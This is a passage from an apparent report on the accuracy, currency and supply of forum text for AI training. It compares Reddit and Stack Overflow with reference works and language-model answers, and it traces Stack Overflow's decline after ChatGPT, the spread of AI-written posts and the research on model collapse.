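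For *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (2016), Cole, Watkins and Kleine asked eight doctors and nine lay people to rate 25 threads on HIV, diabetes and chickenpox. The threads came from Reddit and from two sites popular in Britain, Mumsnet and Patient. Raters scored each thread from 1 (best) to 5 on accuracy, completeness and three other qualities, so totals could range from 5 to 25.

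In *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments*, Farrell (2018), a librarian, checked the advice that parents gave each other on two parenting forums against UpToDate, DynaMed and two similar reference works that summarise medical evidence for clinicians.

The table also includes two studies of other communities: *Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems* and *Assessment of information quality in the largest Danish Facebook group*, on asthma and allergies.

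| Community | What the graders judged | Favourable result | Unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two skin-care subreddits | 300 top comments | Average accuracy 3.28 out of 5 | 31% gave a diagnosis that no dermatologist gave |
| Reddit, Mumsnet and Patient | 25 threads, 78 complete ratings | 81% in the better half of the scale (5–15) | 4% in the worst band (21–25) |
| BabyCenter | 74 replies with advice | 54% at least partly supported | 16% at least partly refuted |
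| WhattoExpect | 337 replies with advice | 47% at least partly supported | 6% at least partly refuted |
| Gastroenterology forum | Replies to patients | 35% rational | 4.4% harmful |
| Danish Facebook group | 7,515 comments | 11% useful | 12% misleading |

The unfavourable results range from 4% to 31%, largely because the researchers counted different things, and harmful replies are much rarer than wrong guesses about a rash. The three dermatologists also found the photos difficult. They all agreed on a diagnosis for only 52% of the posts, and they recommended seeing a dermatologist in 89% of their assessments. They could see the Reddit comment while making their own diagnosis, which may have made the comment seem more accurate than it was.

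Much of the text in these communities contains no medical information. In the Danish group, 77% of comments were neither useful nor misleading. Developers who filter out short posts will remove a lot of this material, so the error rate in what remains could be higher or lower than the site's.

### Encyclopedias

In the best-known test of reference text, published in December 2005, reporters at the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of entries on the same scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopaedia Britannica, without saying which was which. In 42 usable reviews, the experts listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia entry and three per Britannica entry. They found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia.

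Britannica's publisher objected in 2006 that some reviewers had seen only excerpts, which made omissions look like errors, and that *Nature* had not checked the reviewers' complaints. The journal's editors stood by the comparison.

*Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring et al., 2014) compared the German Wikipedia's articles on 100 drugs with pharmacology textbooks. It found 99.7% of the information accurate, and the articles covered 83.8% of the textbooks' content. Results for the English Wikipedia were similar.

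Some of the gap between 99.7% and the forum figures reflects the subject matter, because a textbook fact about a drug is much easier to get right than advice to a parent about a sick child. But the gap is wide enough that reference text is almost certainly more accurate on settled facts. Professional expertise probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since volunteers write both Wikipedia and forums. Wikipedia's editors work on one shared text and expect each other to cite sources, whereas Farrell noticed that few parents gave a source for their advice.

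### Currency

A correct answer can become wrong within a few years. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, looked for answers with a comment containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They excluded threads in which the same word appeared in the question or an answer, because those threads might be about old software. This left 52,177 answers from the site's August 2017 data. They checked a sample of 669 by hand and found that 75% were obsolete.

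That is about 0.2% of the 23 million answers on the site at the time. The figure counts only answers that a reader had commented on in one of four phrasings, so it isn't an estimate of how many answers were out of date.

In 58.4% of the cases Zhang and colleagues studied, the comment saying an answer was obsolete came within 24 hours of the answer. They conclude that more than half of the obsolete answers were probably obsolete when posted, often because the author didn't know about a newer method. This is reasonable for the answers they studied, but their sample probably under-represents answers that became obsolete slowly. A new answer gets attention from the asker and from other people answering, while a ten-year-old one may have no readers who know enough to object.

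Most of the answers went out of date because a programming language or third-party library changed. Answers to questions tagged node.js, ajax, android or objective-c were more likely than others to become obsolete. Some obsolete answers still work on older versions of the software, while others don't work at all. Official documentation usually states which version it describes. Stack Overflow's developers told Zhang and colleagues that they were interested in adding version tags to answers, which would give readers the same information.

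Medical advice also goes out of date. When Cole, Watkins and Kleine collected their threads in 2015, British health policy treated chickenpox as a mild childhood illness and recommended the vaccine only for high-risk groups. In August 2025 the British government announced that it would offer the vaccine to young children in England from 2026. A British parent's post from 2015 may have matched official advice then but be out of date now. Reference works also go out of date, but they have editors whose job is to revise old text, while a forum relies on someone happening to come back and update a post.

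### Unusual problems, experience and disagreement

Forums have their clearest advantage on problems that reference works don't cover. Official documentation describes how software should behave, so it rarely mentions a crash that happens only when particular versions of two libraries run together. A forum may have a thread by someone who had the same crash. Nobody seems to have measured how often forums cover problems that documentation omits, so the evidence is indirect.

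Farrell found that about a quarter of the advice on the parenting forums was neither supported nor contradicted in any of the four reference works. On WhattoExpect, this was true of 36 of the 38 pieces of advice on reflux, gas and vomiting. Much of the advice concerned natural remedies that nobody had properly tested, and Farrell suggests that some evidence may not have reached the reference works yet. A model trained on the forums would learn much more about what parents try than one trained only on reference text, but it would also learn remedies that may do nothing.

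First-hand accounts are easier to defend when writers present them as personal experience. In *Information Sharing in Neurosurgery Topics Among Pediatric Patients and Loved Ones*, researchers read Reddit threads about children's neurosurgery and found no obvious misinformation. Commenters mostly described what had happened to them, noted that other cases might differ, and told people to ask their doctors. Such accounts can also describe what the weeks after an operation are like for a family, which a textbook's list of side effects can't convey well.

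Threads can also preserve disagreement. The doctors who rated threads for Cole, Watkins and Kleine sometimes disagreed about what counted as good advice. On a thread asking whether five months was too young to expose a baby to chickenpox, one doctor gave a total of 10, in the best band, and another gave 23, in the worst. Raters mostly agreed on which threads were good but not on which were bad. A reference entry may give a single recommendation with no sign that competent people dispute it.

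Disagreement on a forum is useful only if readers can tell which side is informed, and votes are an unreliable guide to that. Developers also often remove the disagreement from training data. If they keep only the top-scoring answers, or make each comment a separate document, the model is left with one side of the argument.

### How people correct errors

Anyone who spots a mistake on Wikipedia can overwrite it, and the next reader sees the corrected text. Wikipedia's editors worked through the errors from *Nature*'s comparison within weeks of getting the list. Those entries had unusual publicity, but the drug articles in Kräenbring and colleagues' sample averaged about 260 edits each, so frequent revision is normal for popular subjects.

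People on forums usually correct a post by replying to it, and the wrong post often stays up. Of the obsolete answers that Zhang and colleagues confirmed by hand, only 20.5% were ever updated. When users did react, they took 118 days on average. Askers had accepted 44% of the flagged answers, and the researchers found no case of an asker moving the accepted mark to an updated or newer answer.

Preparing the training data can also remove the correction. The Pile's "Q:" and "A:" format has no place for comments, so a model trained on it would see an obsolete answer without the comment marking it as obsolete. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn kept each answer with its comments when they built SOBert, which would preserve the warning.

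Bizzotto, Schulz and de Bruijn (2023), in *The "Loci" of Misinformation and Its Correction*, had two psychologists code 1,534 posts and comments in 144 threads from two Italian Facebook groups about mental health. The psychologists found misinformation in 26.1% of them. At least some of it went uncorrected in 58% of the threads, and someone corrected it in another 20%.

These numbers overstate the problem. More than half of the misinformation consisted of statements that were inappropriate in context, such as a group member suggesting that another might have an anxiety disorder. Claims that were false for lack of scientific evidence made up 118 of the 1,534 statements, or about 8%. The researchers also read only direct comments on each post, not the replies to those comments, where many people would correct a mistake. The true share of uncorrected threads is therefore probably lower than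 58%.

The comparison between the group moderated by experts and the group moderated by ordinary members is more informative, because the same coders applied the same rules to both.

| | Expert-led group | Peer-led group |
|---|---|---|
| Statements with misinformation | 21% | 32% |
| Threads with misinformation that someone corrected | 19 of 53 (36%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |

Across both groups, 18% of moderators' statements corrected someone, compared with 5% of members' statements. Moderators spread misinformation at about the same rate as everyone else, 25% against 26%. With only two groups, other differences between them could explain the result, but it fits the idea that forum accuracy varies with who runs the forum. This is one reason for developers to choose communities individually rather than assume a single error rate for all of Reddit.

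### Answers from language models

The most quoted comparison between Stack Overflow and a chatbot is now out of date. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5. They spent about 216 hours checking its answers sentence by sentence against the accepted answers, official documentation and other sources, and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

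This test was strict, because a single wrong statement made an answer fail. Most of the encyclopedia entries in *Nature*'s comparison would presumably have failed it too, since they averaged three or four errors each. The researchers also used the accepted answers as part of the answer key, so the study does not measure how often those human answers were wrong. Accepted answers may not be the only good ones, since 48% of ChatGPT's answers were fully correct but only 22% were consistent with the accepted answer, which means at least 26% were correct but different.

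ChatGPT did worse on less viewed and newer questions, where a forum might be expected to help most. It made errors on 45% of the most viewed questions and 58% of the least viewed, which had about 42 views each. It also made errors on 47% of questions from before its release and 58% of newer ones. Kabir and colleagues take this as a sign that the model did better on topics with more coverage in its training data.

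In a small follow-up, 12 programmers compared the two kinds of answer. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, often because the answers were thorough and well written. They missed the errors in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. Voters on a forum presumably make similar mistakes when a wrong answer is well written.

A 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, now dated, took 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a subreddit where verified doctors answer the public, and had health professionals compare the doctors' replies with ChatGPT's. The professionals preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated its replies higher for quality, according to *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models*. They judged 45.1% of the chatbot's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*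 (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026). But the chatbot's replies were about four times as long as the doctors', and the study did not count factual errors.

Later studies had mixed results. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, a large group of online participants also preferred the chatbot's replies, but they gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies that they believed a doctor had written. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, health professionals, mostly doctors, asked questions about drug treatment, and ChatGPT's replies contained factual errors three to eight times as often as replies written by doctors. A volunteer's quick reply to a stranger on Reddit is easier to outperform than a specialist's considered answer to a colleague.

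In the newest comparable study, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (October 2026), Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues collected the 50 most recent health questions on r/AskDocs on one day in June 2025, each with the most upvoted reply from a user tagged as a physician. Eleven weeks later they put the same questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four doctors then rated all 150 answers on ten qualities, including accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy, by agreeing or disagreeing that the answer showed each one.

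| Source of the answer | Result on the ten qualities |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 90% agreement on nine |
| GPT-5 | Over 90% agreement on seven |
| Replies tagged as physicians' | At least 45% disagreement on nine |

The Reddit replies had a significantly higher share of negative ratings than the models' answers on every quality except citing sources, where the three were similar. The result for accuracy goes further than Ayers and colleagues' finding about general quality.

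There are good reasons to discount some of the gap. Cornelisse and colleagues say they were testing their rubric, not the doctors. They designed it for AI output, and a two-sentence reply will lose marks for completeness even if it is sound. They also told raters to base the mark in each category on the most serious flaw. The raters weren't told the source of each answer, but a Reddit reply is easy to recognise. The sample was small, and the researchers didn't verify the physician tags.

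Even with those caveats, working doctors judged the 2025 models' answers better than the most popular physician reply on a well-moderated subreddit. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No one seems to have done a similar hand-graded comparison of accepted Stack Overflow answers with those of a 2025 or 2026 model. The 52% error rate from 2023 is not useful for judging current models.

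A model trained partly on forum posts can outperform them because it learns from thousands of discussions of a problem, as well as from textbooks and official guidance, and because developers then train it further to give complete and careful answers. A post that a user finds through a search hasn't been averaged with other sources, which is also why a single bad post can do so much damage when a system looks it up.

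### How a bad post reaches a user

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries at the top of its search results, suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. People soon traced the advice to a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier, which gave the same quantity and also specified non-toxic glue.

Training is one of two routes by which forum text can reach a user. A model is trained on a post once or a few times among trillions of tokens, and each time its parameters change very slightly. The Reddit comment recommending glue on pizza is about 300 characters long, or roughly 70 tokens, so it would make up about one part in 90 billion of a six-trillion-token training run. A careful filter might have excluded it, since Dolma's rules remove Reddit comments under 500 characters. This one joke is therefore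 unlikely to teach a model to recommend glue on pizza.

With retrieval, the system searches for pages when the user asks a question and gives the model text from them to base its answer on. The same comment might then be a tenth of everything the model reads before answering, and the model is likely to treat it as advice if the system has selected it as relevant. The words "cheese" and "stick" make the comment an excellent match for the question, and a search for relevant text doesn't check whether the author was joking.

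Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave much the same explanation for the errors at the end of that month. She wrote that AI Overviews draw on search results as well as what the model learned in training, and that the system had misread some pages. She said forums were often a good source of first-hand information but sometimes gave unhelpful advice, citing the glue as an example. Google then limited the use of humour and satire, and of user posts in answers where they could mislead people.

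Training and retrieval pass on different kinds of error. Training favours mistakes that many people repeat. The code that accepts any security certificate is probably one of these, since it was in 180,388 apps and could have appeared many times in a model's training data. Retrieval is more exposed to isolated mistakes, especially on unusual questions for which the search finds only a few pages. Forums are most valuable for those same questions, so a system that ignored forums to avoid joke answers would also lose fixes for obscure bugs.

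Errors are also easier to correct when a system retrieves forum answers than when a model is trained on them. If a Stack Overflow user corrects an answer, a retrieval system can use the new version as soon as its index updates, and a link lets the reader check the source. A model that learned the old version keeps it until its developers train the model again, and it normally can't identify the post it learned from. Google could, within days, change which pages its summaries used. Removing a widespread misconception from a trained model takes longer, because it may have learned the same thing from thousands of posts.

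## Why demand rose and supply fell after ChatGPT

A company may pay for forum data to get old posts for pretraining, human judgments (such as votes, accepted answers and critical replies) for training and testing models, or fresh posts that a chatbot can look up when a user asks about something recent. Demand for all three has risen since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but scarcity affects them very differently.

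Any number of developers can train on the same thread from 2015, and many already had copies of the Stack Exchange dump and the Pushshift archive when ChatGPT appeared. Permission to use forum text became scarcer because the sites began to restrict and charge for access, as the next section explains. Text that a buyer could safely assume a person had written also became scarcer.

New human judgments depend on people continuing to post and vote. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compares activity on Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT's release. Answers fell by 22%, from 543,533 to 425,391, and questions with an accepted answer fell by 26%. Developers can replace some of these judgments by paying annotators or using a model as the judge.

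Scarcity affects fresh posts most directly. If nobody has written about a bug in last month's version of a library, a search system has no thread to find. Demand for fresh posts is also newer. ChatGPT couldn't search the web when it launched, but by the end of 2024 both ChatGPT and Google were answering questions from pages they had just looked up.

### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Anyone can count Stack Overflow's questions with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a query tool. These monthly figures come from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German technology site.

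| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Users had posted 808 new questions in October 2026 by the 24th, a pace of about a thousand for the month. That is 99% fewer than in the month ChatGPT was released.

Counts for single months are uncertain. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) used the same tool in August and got 1,076 questions for June and 1,442 for July. KIberblick later got 1,705 for June and 1,175 for July. The tool leaves out deleted questions, which would explain the drop in the July count but not the rise in the June count. Deletion also means that older months once had more questions than the tool now shows, so the real decline is probably a little steeper.

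The counts don't show how much of the fall ChatGPT caused. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated this by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites where they expected ChatGPT to matter less. They chose Stack Overflow's Russian-language version and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and Stack Exchange's two mathematics sites because the free ChatGPT of the time was bad at mathematics.

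Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on the comparison sites (C) from the change on Stack Overflow (S). In logarithms of weekly posts, the effect is

β = (log S_after − log S_before) − (log C_after − log C_before)

and the percentage fall is 1 − e^β. They estimated β at −0.163, which is a fall of 15% averaged over the six months after the release. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. For questions alone the average fall was 10%, and that estimate is less certain.

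Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider 25% a lower bound, because some people in Russia and China got around the block on ChatGPT and some mathematicians used it too. They did not extend the comparison past May 2023. By 2024, good models were available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the four comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI.

### Earlier decline, moderation and the ban

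Stack Overflow was shrinking before ChatGPT. The weekly total of questions and answers fell from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates the steady fall in questions to about June 2020 and notes growing criticism of the site's moderation from 2018. Moderators closed duplicate and off-topic questions quickly, and beginners often struggled to post a question that stayed open. PPC Land cites research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score.

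But the earlier decline was much too slow to explain what followed. PPC Land's yearly totals for Stack Overflow fell from 1,855,259 questions in 2020 to 1,336,266 in 2022, or about 15% a year. At that rate the site would have had roughly 820,000 questions in 2025, but it had 108,981. Moderation was also strict for years before the collapse, but it may have contributed, since people who disliked asking on Stack Overflow had good reason to leave once they had somewhere else to ask.

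Another possible cause is Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers, which began five days after the release. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) cites earlier work that found fewer questions and answers after the ban. The effects of two events five days apart are nearly impossible to separate in weekly data. But the gap that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured grew over several months, which fits the gradual spread of a new tool better than a single rule change.

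The share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to surveys summarised in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

### Which questions and people disappeared

Posts tended to fall more in programming languages with more public code for models to learn from. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between the number of public code repositories in a language and the change in its posts, and widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript lost the most.

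In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues used a language model to sort 54,600 questions, mainly about Python, by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. If those shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions still fell, from about 16,000 a month to about 2,000.

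Studies disagree about who left. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found that the accounts still asking questions were older on average, so newer users had dropped out. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-time posters declined least, by 8%, compared with about 22% for people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that an Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that high-reputation users withdrew at an accelerating rate.

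These results may be compatible. Burtch and colleagues looked only at people asking questions, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back more on answering. A site could lose both beginners' questions and experts' answers. The lost answers matter more for training data because they contain the solutions.

Stack Overflow disputes the idea that it is dying. In a reply of 29 October 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its head of community said that 64% of surveyed developers visit less often for simple questions, but that they also report asking harder ones and checking AI answers on the site. Even if this is true, the site is gaining very little new material. Its archive holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, but it gained fewer than a thousand questions in September 2026.

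### Reddit did not follow

Burtch and colleagues compared the number of questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics with the same months a year earlier and found a marked decline. They also estimated that the site had lost about a million daily visitors, or 12%, by comparing its traffic with that of a combination of other popular websites that had closely tracked it before ChatGPT's release. But they found no year-on-year decline in subreddits about the same programming topics.

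They attribute the difference to "social fabric", meaning that people go to Reddit partly for company, and ChatGPT is a poorer substitute for company than for a code snippet. Their data end in March 2023, and other differences between the sites, such as moderation, could also explain the result.

A larger test supports the main finding. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities, including r/legaladvice, r/techsupport and r/AskDocs, with 90 hobby communities such as r/knitting. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts to the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones. The 95% confidence interval includes a relative fall of up to 3.4%.

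They then repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. Some of these dates produced large "effects" because different kinds of community had been growing or shrinking at different rates for years. These trends probably explain why an earlier study, which compared advice communities only with themselves a year before, reported an 8.3% fall.

After ChatGPT's release, posts to six "curiosity" communities fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities. But the curiosity communities had already been losing about 18% of their posts a year for at least five years, for reasons that predate chatbots. This shrinking group includes r/explainlikeimfive, which supplied positive examples for the *DataComp-LM* quality classifier.

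Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, posts to the advice communities rose 24% relative to posts to the hobby communities. Ibrahim and Zaki don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because Google started to feature Reddit content more over the same period. They cite an estimate that Google's AI Overviews raised comments by 12% in the communities it indexed, with no detectable change in posts. So a retrieval system can increase the supply of forum text when it sends readers to the source, although the Stack Overflow figures show that this doesn't always happen.

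### The ban on ChatGPT answers and the moderators' strike

Steady post counts are less reassuring if machines wrote some of the posts. Stack Overflow faced this problem almost immediately and banned ChatGPT's answers on 5 December 2022. According to Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, the moderators' reason was accuracy, because the answers read well but were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them.

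The ban was hard to enforce. In May 2023 the company told moderators to stop relying on AI detectors, because it believed they were suspending people who had written their own answers. Many moderators thought this left them almost no way to remove AI answers, and they went on strike from June until 2 August.

Liu looked for traces of AI text in 3.8 million answers on 170 other Stack Exchange sites, many of which had similar rules, by tracking 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". From spring 2023, the share of answers containing them was about 14% above its earlier trend. To check that this wasn't ordinary drift in language, Liu made 1,000 lists of other words with the same frequencies. The largest rise among these lists was 7%.

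The rise was uneven across sites. On the third of sites where people edited answers least, the words rose by about 29% relative to the control words, and on the most edited third they didn't change. Small product and cryptocurrency sites such as Magento and Monero rose most, while Skeptics and Role-playing Games showed no change. The pattern followed how often people revised their own answers, and edits by other users contributed little. Perhaps people who care enough to revise an answer are less likely to paste one in, but Liu couldn't observe who used ChatGPT. The word counts also don't measure the percentage of answers written by AI. They are most useful to a developer deciding which sites to trust.

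### How much of Reddit is AI-written

Several groups have estimated this share with detectors, and the results depend heavily on the detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector catches a fraction s of AI text and wrongly flags a fraction f of human text. If the true share of AI text is p, the share it flags is

q = ps + (1 − p)f, which gives p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector and ran it on 982,440 Reddit comments. It flagged 1.31% in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 2.45% in July 2024. Its false-positive rate on older Reddit comments was 1.70%. If it catches 98% of AI text, roughly its accuracy on their benchmark, the true share in July 2024 was about 1%. The same correction hardly changes their figure for Quora, where the flagged share rose from 2.06% to 38.95%.

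La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, also found little AI text on Reddit overall between 2022 and 2024, but with peaks in particular communities. It made up 6.3% of the long comments they analysed on r/askscience in July 2023, and 8.5% on r/teenagers in February 2023. They counted a comment only if it had at least 250 tokens and the detector's confidence was at least 99%, so they probably missed a good deal of AI text. AI comments received about as many votes as human ones, and sometimes more, so a minimum score, the standard filter for Reddit data, wouldn't keep them out.

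More recent estimates are higher, and come from companies that sell detectors. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, Pangram found that 3% of Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words, and 13% of longer ones, were fully AI-generated between April and June 2026. Pangram puts its false-positive rate at 0.01%. The data came from users of its browser extension who had agreed to share it, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* (2026), and these users may not read a typical selection of Reddit posts. The detector company Originality.ai gives a figure of 15% in *15% of Reddit Posts are Likely AI-generated in 2025*. Even if Pangram's numbers are only roughly right, they are a problem for developers, because the usual length filters favour longer posts, where the AI share is about four times as high.

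Nobody has a good measurement of how many comments are AI-generated, and comments contain most of the answers. Ibrahim and Zaki tested a detector called Fast-DetectGPT on text from four language models. On posts, its AUC was between 0.88 and 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing. On comments, its AUC was 0.79 for GPT-4o and between 0.55 and 0.66 for the other three models. A second detector did better, but its AUC was only 0.70 for GLM-5.2, the newest of the four.

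One study found that the share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones, while comments showed no extra rise. The result for posts is fairly solid. The result for comments is weak evidence about newer models, because the detectors mostly can't distinguish their replies from a person's.

### The value of text from before ChatGPT

Ordinary web pages contain more AI-generated text than Reddit does. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) sampled 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl. Among pages in the July 2026 crawl that dated from after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship.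 The two studies agree fairly well, but both used Pangram's open detector, so any systematic error in it affects both.

A post's date is a simple substitute for a detector of AI-generated text. Sun and colleagues used posts from 2018 to 2021 as their examples of human writing, and Ibrahim and Zaki used the months before December 2022 as their baseline. An early date doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the text, because spammers used cruder text generators before 2022, and the Stack Exchange dump stores the latest version of each answer, so an answer from 2021 could contain text added in 2023. Such late edits seem to be rare. Liu found that only 1.7% of the edited answers from 2021 and 2022 had their first edit after November 2022.

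Pre-2022 text doesn't cover software, laws or medicines that came later. Its value also depends on how much training on AI-generated text harms models, and the research on this is easy to overstate.

The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov and colleagues. They fine-tuned the smallest OPT model on Wikipedia text, had it write new text, trained the next model on that output, and repeated the process. Quality fell with each generation, and by the ninth, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

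In that experiment each generation's output replaced the previous training data, which is not how developers work. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), studied what happens when the original data stay and the model's output accumulates beside them. Their proof concerns linear regression, where a model estimates parameters θ from noisy data. Suppose each generation adds a block of data of the same size, and the noise in block n would shift the estimate by eₙ if the model trained on that block alone. With replacement, θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + eₙ. With accumulation, the new block is only 1/n of the data, so θₙ = θₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n. The expected squared error E after n generations is then

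- with replacement: Eₙ = n × E₁
- with accumulation: Eₙ = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁, which never exceeds 1.65 × E₁

The error grows without limit in the first case and levels off in the second. Experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

The web resembles the second case more than the first, since old posts remain when new ones appear. But *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), a different analysis of regression, found that even a small fraction of synthetic data can stop additional data from helping. Neither proof covers a large language model trained on filtered text.

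In 2024 del Rio-Chanona and colleagues wrote that model output was probably an ineffective substitute for human text, and compared training on it to photocopying a photocopy. This now looks too pessimistic. Olmo 3's developers trained on questions that another model had written from Reddit posts, and scores went up. Those questions were based on human text, and the team tested each dataset before using it, but nobody tests the AI answers that users paste into forums. The more immediate danger of such answers is probably that some are wrong and carry no label, which matters even if model collapse never happens.

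### How often AI answers cite Reddit

The sources that AI products cite reflect the demand for fresh posts. Most published figures on these citations come from marketing companies, which sell advice on how to appear in AI answers and so benefit when citations look important.

Profound, one of these companies, counted 680 million citations between August 2024 and June 2025. Reddit received 6.6% of Perplexity's citations, 2.2% of those in Google's AI Overviews and 1.8% of ChatGPT's. Wikipedia received 7.8% of ChatGPT's. Among citations to Perplexity's ten most-cited sites, Reddit's share was 46.7%. People have quoted both 6.6% and 46.7% as Reddit's share.

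The figures also change quickly. Semrush, another marketing company, found that the share of ChatGPT responses citing Reddit at least once fell from close to 60% in early August 2025 to about 10% by mid-September. One suggested cause is that Google stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at a time in September, which would have hidden threads that rank below the first page. Reddit's content can't have become six times less useful in six weeks, so the change must have come from how ChatGPT searches or how Semrush sampled its responses. Citation counts from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how much any product relies on Reddit now.

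Citations also reflect only part of the demand, because a system may read a thread without citing it, and a model may have learned from Reddit in training without citing it.

### What could replace forum data

Some substitutes for forum data come from chatbot conversations. When a programmer asks ChatGPT about an error, OpenAI gets the question and often a follow-up about whether the fix worked. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned that this would favour the companies with the most users, since the exchange is private and competitors can't train on it. Knowledge that used to accumulate in public now stays in company logs. These logs have no votes from other experts, and a user who leaves without a follow-up may have solved the problem or given up.

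Paid experts are a proven source of human judgments. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, mostly to prompts from its own customers. Raters preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. A more recent comparison by Banerjee and colleagues supports this, since guideline-based annotations improved their models and Reddit votes made them worse.

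For code, the strongest alternative to forum data is training on tasks whose results can be checked. The developer gives the model a programming problem, runs its program against a set of tests, and rewards the model when the tests pass. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model (January 2025) largely this way, with automatic checks on mathematics and code. In the earlier Python example, a test would input a list such as [30, 10, 30, 20] and require [30, 10, 20] as output. The suggestion to use a set should fail once a test shows that it changes the order, however many votes it had. Repeating the tests takes little compute and doesn't depend on whether the asker understood the answer.

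Models have become far better at programming since 2022, while Stack Overflow lost 99% of its new questions, so a shortage of new threads clearly hasn't stopped them from improving. The shortage may still have hurt them in ways nobody has measured. The models also had the old archive to learn from, so their progress doesn't show that they would have done as well without any forum data.

The case that language models still need forum data rests mostly on new software. KIberblick argues that threads about new frameworks and versions hardly appear any more, and that it's an open question whether documentation and code can make up for them. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* quotes a researcher who similarly says that AI tools are shrinking the communities that produce their new training data. But a coding agent can install the new version, read its source code and try a fix,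 which is much of what people used to do to write a good Stack Overflow answer. That doesn't help with faults the agent can't reproduce, such as those that appear only on a particular company's hardware.

Outside code and mathematics, the substitutes for forum data are weaker. There is no test to run on advice about a difficult landlord or a report of how a laptop held up after two years. A paid expert can judge whether such an answer is sensible, and a language model can write a plausible one, but neither can supply the experience of someone who owned the laptop. Chat logs contain some of this experience, although people usually ask chatbots for experiences rather than describe their own.

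Stack Overflow has launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents post solutions and check each other's. If that works, it could restore a supply of fresh answers about software, but it wouldn't give buyers human-written text or human votes.

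## How access is priced and sold

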